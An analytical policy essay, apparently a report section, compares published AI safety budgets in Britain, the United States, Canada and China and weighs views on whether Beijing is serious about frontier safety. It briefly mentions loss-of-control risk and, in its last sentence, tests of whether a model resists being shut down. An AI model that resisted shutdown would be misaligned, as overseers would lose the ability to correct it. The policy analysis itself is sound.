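Suppose a Chinese developer has a research budget of 1 billion yuan and spends 20 million of it on frontier safety research. It also spends 400 million on content security. Of that, 80 million comes from the research budget and funds research on making models refuse forbidden subjects. The other 320 million comes from the operating budget and pays for moderators and filters.

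| What the hypothetical company counts as safety | Safety (million yuan) | Total (million yuan) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety research only | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Frontier safety and content security research | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| All content security, with its operating costs added to the total | 420 | 1,320 | 32% |
| All content security, with the total unchanged | 420 | 1,000 | 42% |

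The company does the same work in every row, but its safety share exceeds a third only in the last, where it counts 320 million yuan as safety spending and leaves that money out of the total. A rule about safety's share of spending would therefore have to define the total as carefully as it defines safety.

The problem also arises without the double meaning of *anquan*. In October 2026 the British finance ministry announced an AI spending package worth more than £600 million (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). Under the heading "AI Security", HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems.

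AISI's money is at most 20 percent of the package. All four items together come to £415 million, or at most 69 percent. Much of the difference pays for using AI to detect diseases and software flaws, which may protect the public well without making any AI model safer. A minister could truthfully quote either percentage, but neither shows whether Britain has met the target, because the package isn't a research budget.

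### Institutes with published budgets

AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. The extra £120 million would increase its funding considerably, though HM Treasury does not state the period it covers.

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round worth £27 million. The money came from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so not all of it is British public funding. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The largest was worth more than the roughly $750,000 that three early NSFC calls might have provided for safety in total.

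The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Reviewers thought only about one in eight was worth developing, so they invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and financed 60. A much larger fund might have struggled to spend its money well in its first year, which is relevant to the worry that a third of AI budgets would be more than safety researchers could use.

Even this funding is not steady. When AISI announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

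The American centre has far less. Congress gave it at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June the House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill wouldn't itself provide the money, which Congress would have to appropriate separately.

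The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Asia Society reports that the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the post. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

The centre's budget understates what the United States spends on testing. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. The centre's accounts do not include the cost of this work. China's security services may do comparable work in secret, which a search of public documents would also miss.

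Canada works on a smaller scale. Its institute's research programme added four alignment projects in February 2026 as part of the British-led fund, bringing its total to sixteen. Each new project receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

| Body or fund | Published funding | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Testing, research and advice to government |
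| Alignment Project | £27 million in the first round | 60 outside research projects |
| US centre | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Model testing, standards and guidance |
| Canadian institute's research programme | $165,000 for each of four new projects | One year of alignment research |
| CnAISDA | None known | Mostly meetings and international contacts |

The last row makes China look worse than it should because AISI does its own testing, whereas CnAISDA leaves testing to its members. A fairer comparison would be between AISI and the safety teams at Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Those teams' costs are not public, so China might spend more on testing than the American centre, or much less.

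### Has anyone reached a third?

No government or leading developer is known to have reached the one-third target. Britain probably comes closest of the countries compared here, but it is still well short. In the 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years, ministers assigned £2 billion to the national AI plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of this, or 12 percent, was for AISI. Much of the rest pays for computing power and support for companies, so the £2 billion covers more than research.

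Britain's safety share is slightly higher when measured against research money. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or an average of £400 million a year, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Adding AISI's £66 million brings the total to £466 million, and AISI's share is 14 percent. If the extra £120 million also covers four years, the share rises to 19 percent. Some of the research funder's own grants presumably go to safety too, which would raise it further. But AISI also employs policy staff and tests products, while the scientists at Ditchley asked governments to fund research at universities and non-profit groups. Britain's share is much smaller if only that research counts.

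In the United States, the centre's $10 million is about 0.6 percent of average yearly public spending on AI contracts and grants. Obernolte's $100 million would have been about 6 percent. Counting other agencies' safety work would raise both percentages by an unknown amount.

None of the leading companies is known to publish the figure at all, though some might conceivably meet the target under a loose definition.

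Singling China out for missing the one-third target would therefore be unfair. A more modest standard is whether a government reserves some money for frontier safety and says how much. Britain, the United States and Canada all do this, however small the sums. China is not known to do so, apart from funding a few NSFC topics whose connection with severe risks is uncertain.

### Does Beijing mean it?

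Observers have no spending figures, so they judge China's intentions by what its leaders say and how its diplomats behave. They disagree partly because they are asking different questions.

Concordia AI, led by Brian Tse, has documented much of the growth in Chinese safety research. Its *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes China's policy community as apparently open to talks on advanced AI, and notes that the *People's Daily* called AI safety a challenge shared with the United States. It also quotes experts who set conditions, including Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants both countries to exchange methods for evaluating models but says China would not accept rules that Washington alone had written.

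MIRI makes a similar case, citing official statements going back to 2017 to argue that China is willing to coordinate with other countries. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang (丁薛祥) warned in Davos that reckless competition over AI could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. These statements support MIRI's argument better than they support any claim about resources, because a government can make them for years without hiring any safety researchers.

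Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the White House under President Biden, expects little from AI talks with China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, he argues that Beijing mainly wants access to American technology. His best evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where he says the Americans sent leading technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He adds that China has a poor record on arms control and would see any limit on its AI as arms control. He therefore wants tighter export controls to widen the American lead, which he put at eight months. He thinks China would accept and keep an agreement only if it had lost hope of catching up.

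Asia Society's account of Geneva is less favorable to the Americans. It says generalist diplomats and White House security staff ran the channel, and that both governments still lack an institution with technical expertise in frontier models and authority over them. McGuire was closer to the events, but he was also defending his own side's conduct. If Asia Society is right, China may have chosen its delegates as much for lack of suitable officials as out of bad faith.

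McGuire's argument is also about treaties, so his evidence is of little use for judging the safety budget of a laboratory in Shanghai. A government that refuses to let foreigners limit its AI may still pay to keep that AI under control at home, since it would be among the first to suffer if control failed. It could also sign an agreement and fund no safety work.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest take a position between these two in an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers. They see real concern among Chinese experts and real progress in testing, but conclude that frontier safety comes second to AI development and economic growth. They also describe the field in China as far less mature than in the United States. Chinese safety research has grown since then, but no later budget contradicts their assessment. In September 2025, Geopolitechs also found that academic debates on AI governance seemed to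 have limited influence on policy.

### Where the accounts conflict

People disagree about whether Chinese warnings about AI are mainly a show for foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of three prominent researchers, draws largely on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to audiences in China that nobody promoted abroad. This is good evidence that the scientists mean what they say, since we would expect warnings meant for foreigners to be mainly in English. It is weaker evidence about the government, which has its own reasons for speaking.

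Scientists' calls for AI safety, even when sincere, are not a reliable guide to how much their institutions spend on it. Huang Tiejun of BAAI has called for investing as much in responding to AI's risks as in its development. Taken literally, that means half the money, more than the one-third target. He doubted that this was realistic, and BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen also wants safety and capabilities to advance at the same rate, and his Shanghai AI Laboratory has built one of the country's largest groups of safety researchers.

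The other disagreement is over how China's approach to AI safety changes as it catches up. McGuire thinks a narrower gap makes Beijing less willing to accept limits. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and have paid more attention to it as those models approach the frontier. Events in 2026 fit Lu's account, but they haven't tested McGuire's claim, because China has not had to choose between accepting a binding limit and building a faster model.

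### What the 2026 statements say about money

The most senior statement came from Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference in July. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and repeated his April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Chinese ministries take such signals seriously, so the speech makes safety funding more likely. But Arcesati was unsure whether the leadership worries about alignment as safety researchers understand it, and thought the speech could lead to either more technical research or tighter regulation. Regulation can cost the state little because companies pay to comply.

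The agreement with the United States in September is even less informative about resources. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to establish the planned dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". A dialogue needs only a few officials and a travel budget, but a working incident channel costs more because each country needs people who can notice that a model has done something dangerous and understand what happened. Regular staff for that job would be a better sign of commitment than the agreement. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years to produce a lasting arrangement, and warns that a channel created by a leader's endorsement can easily lapse without a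 capable agency to support it.

Also in September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin (陈一新), called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Judging by China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the dangers he described were mostly different from those that concerned the scientists who wanted a national testing body. He wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also discussed espionage and the use of AI to find weaknesses in computer systems.

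He and frontier safety researchers are both concerned about cyberattacks, and some of the same tests would serve both. His other concerns are content security and counter-intelligence. The government could fund such a system generously without paying for any tests of whether a model resists being shut down.
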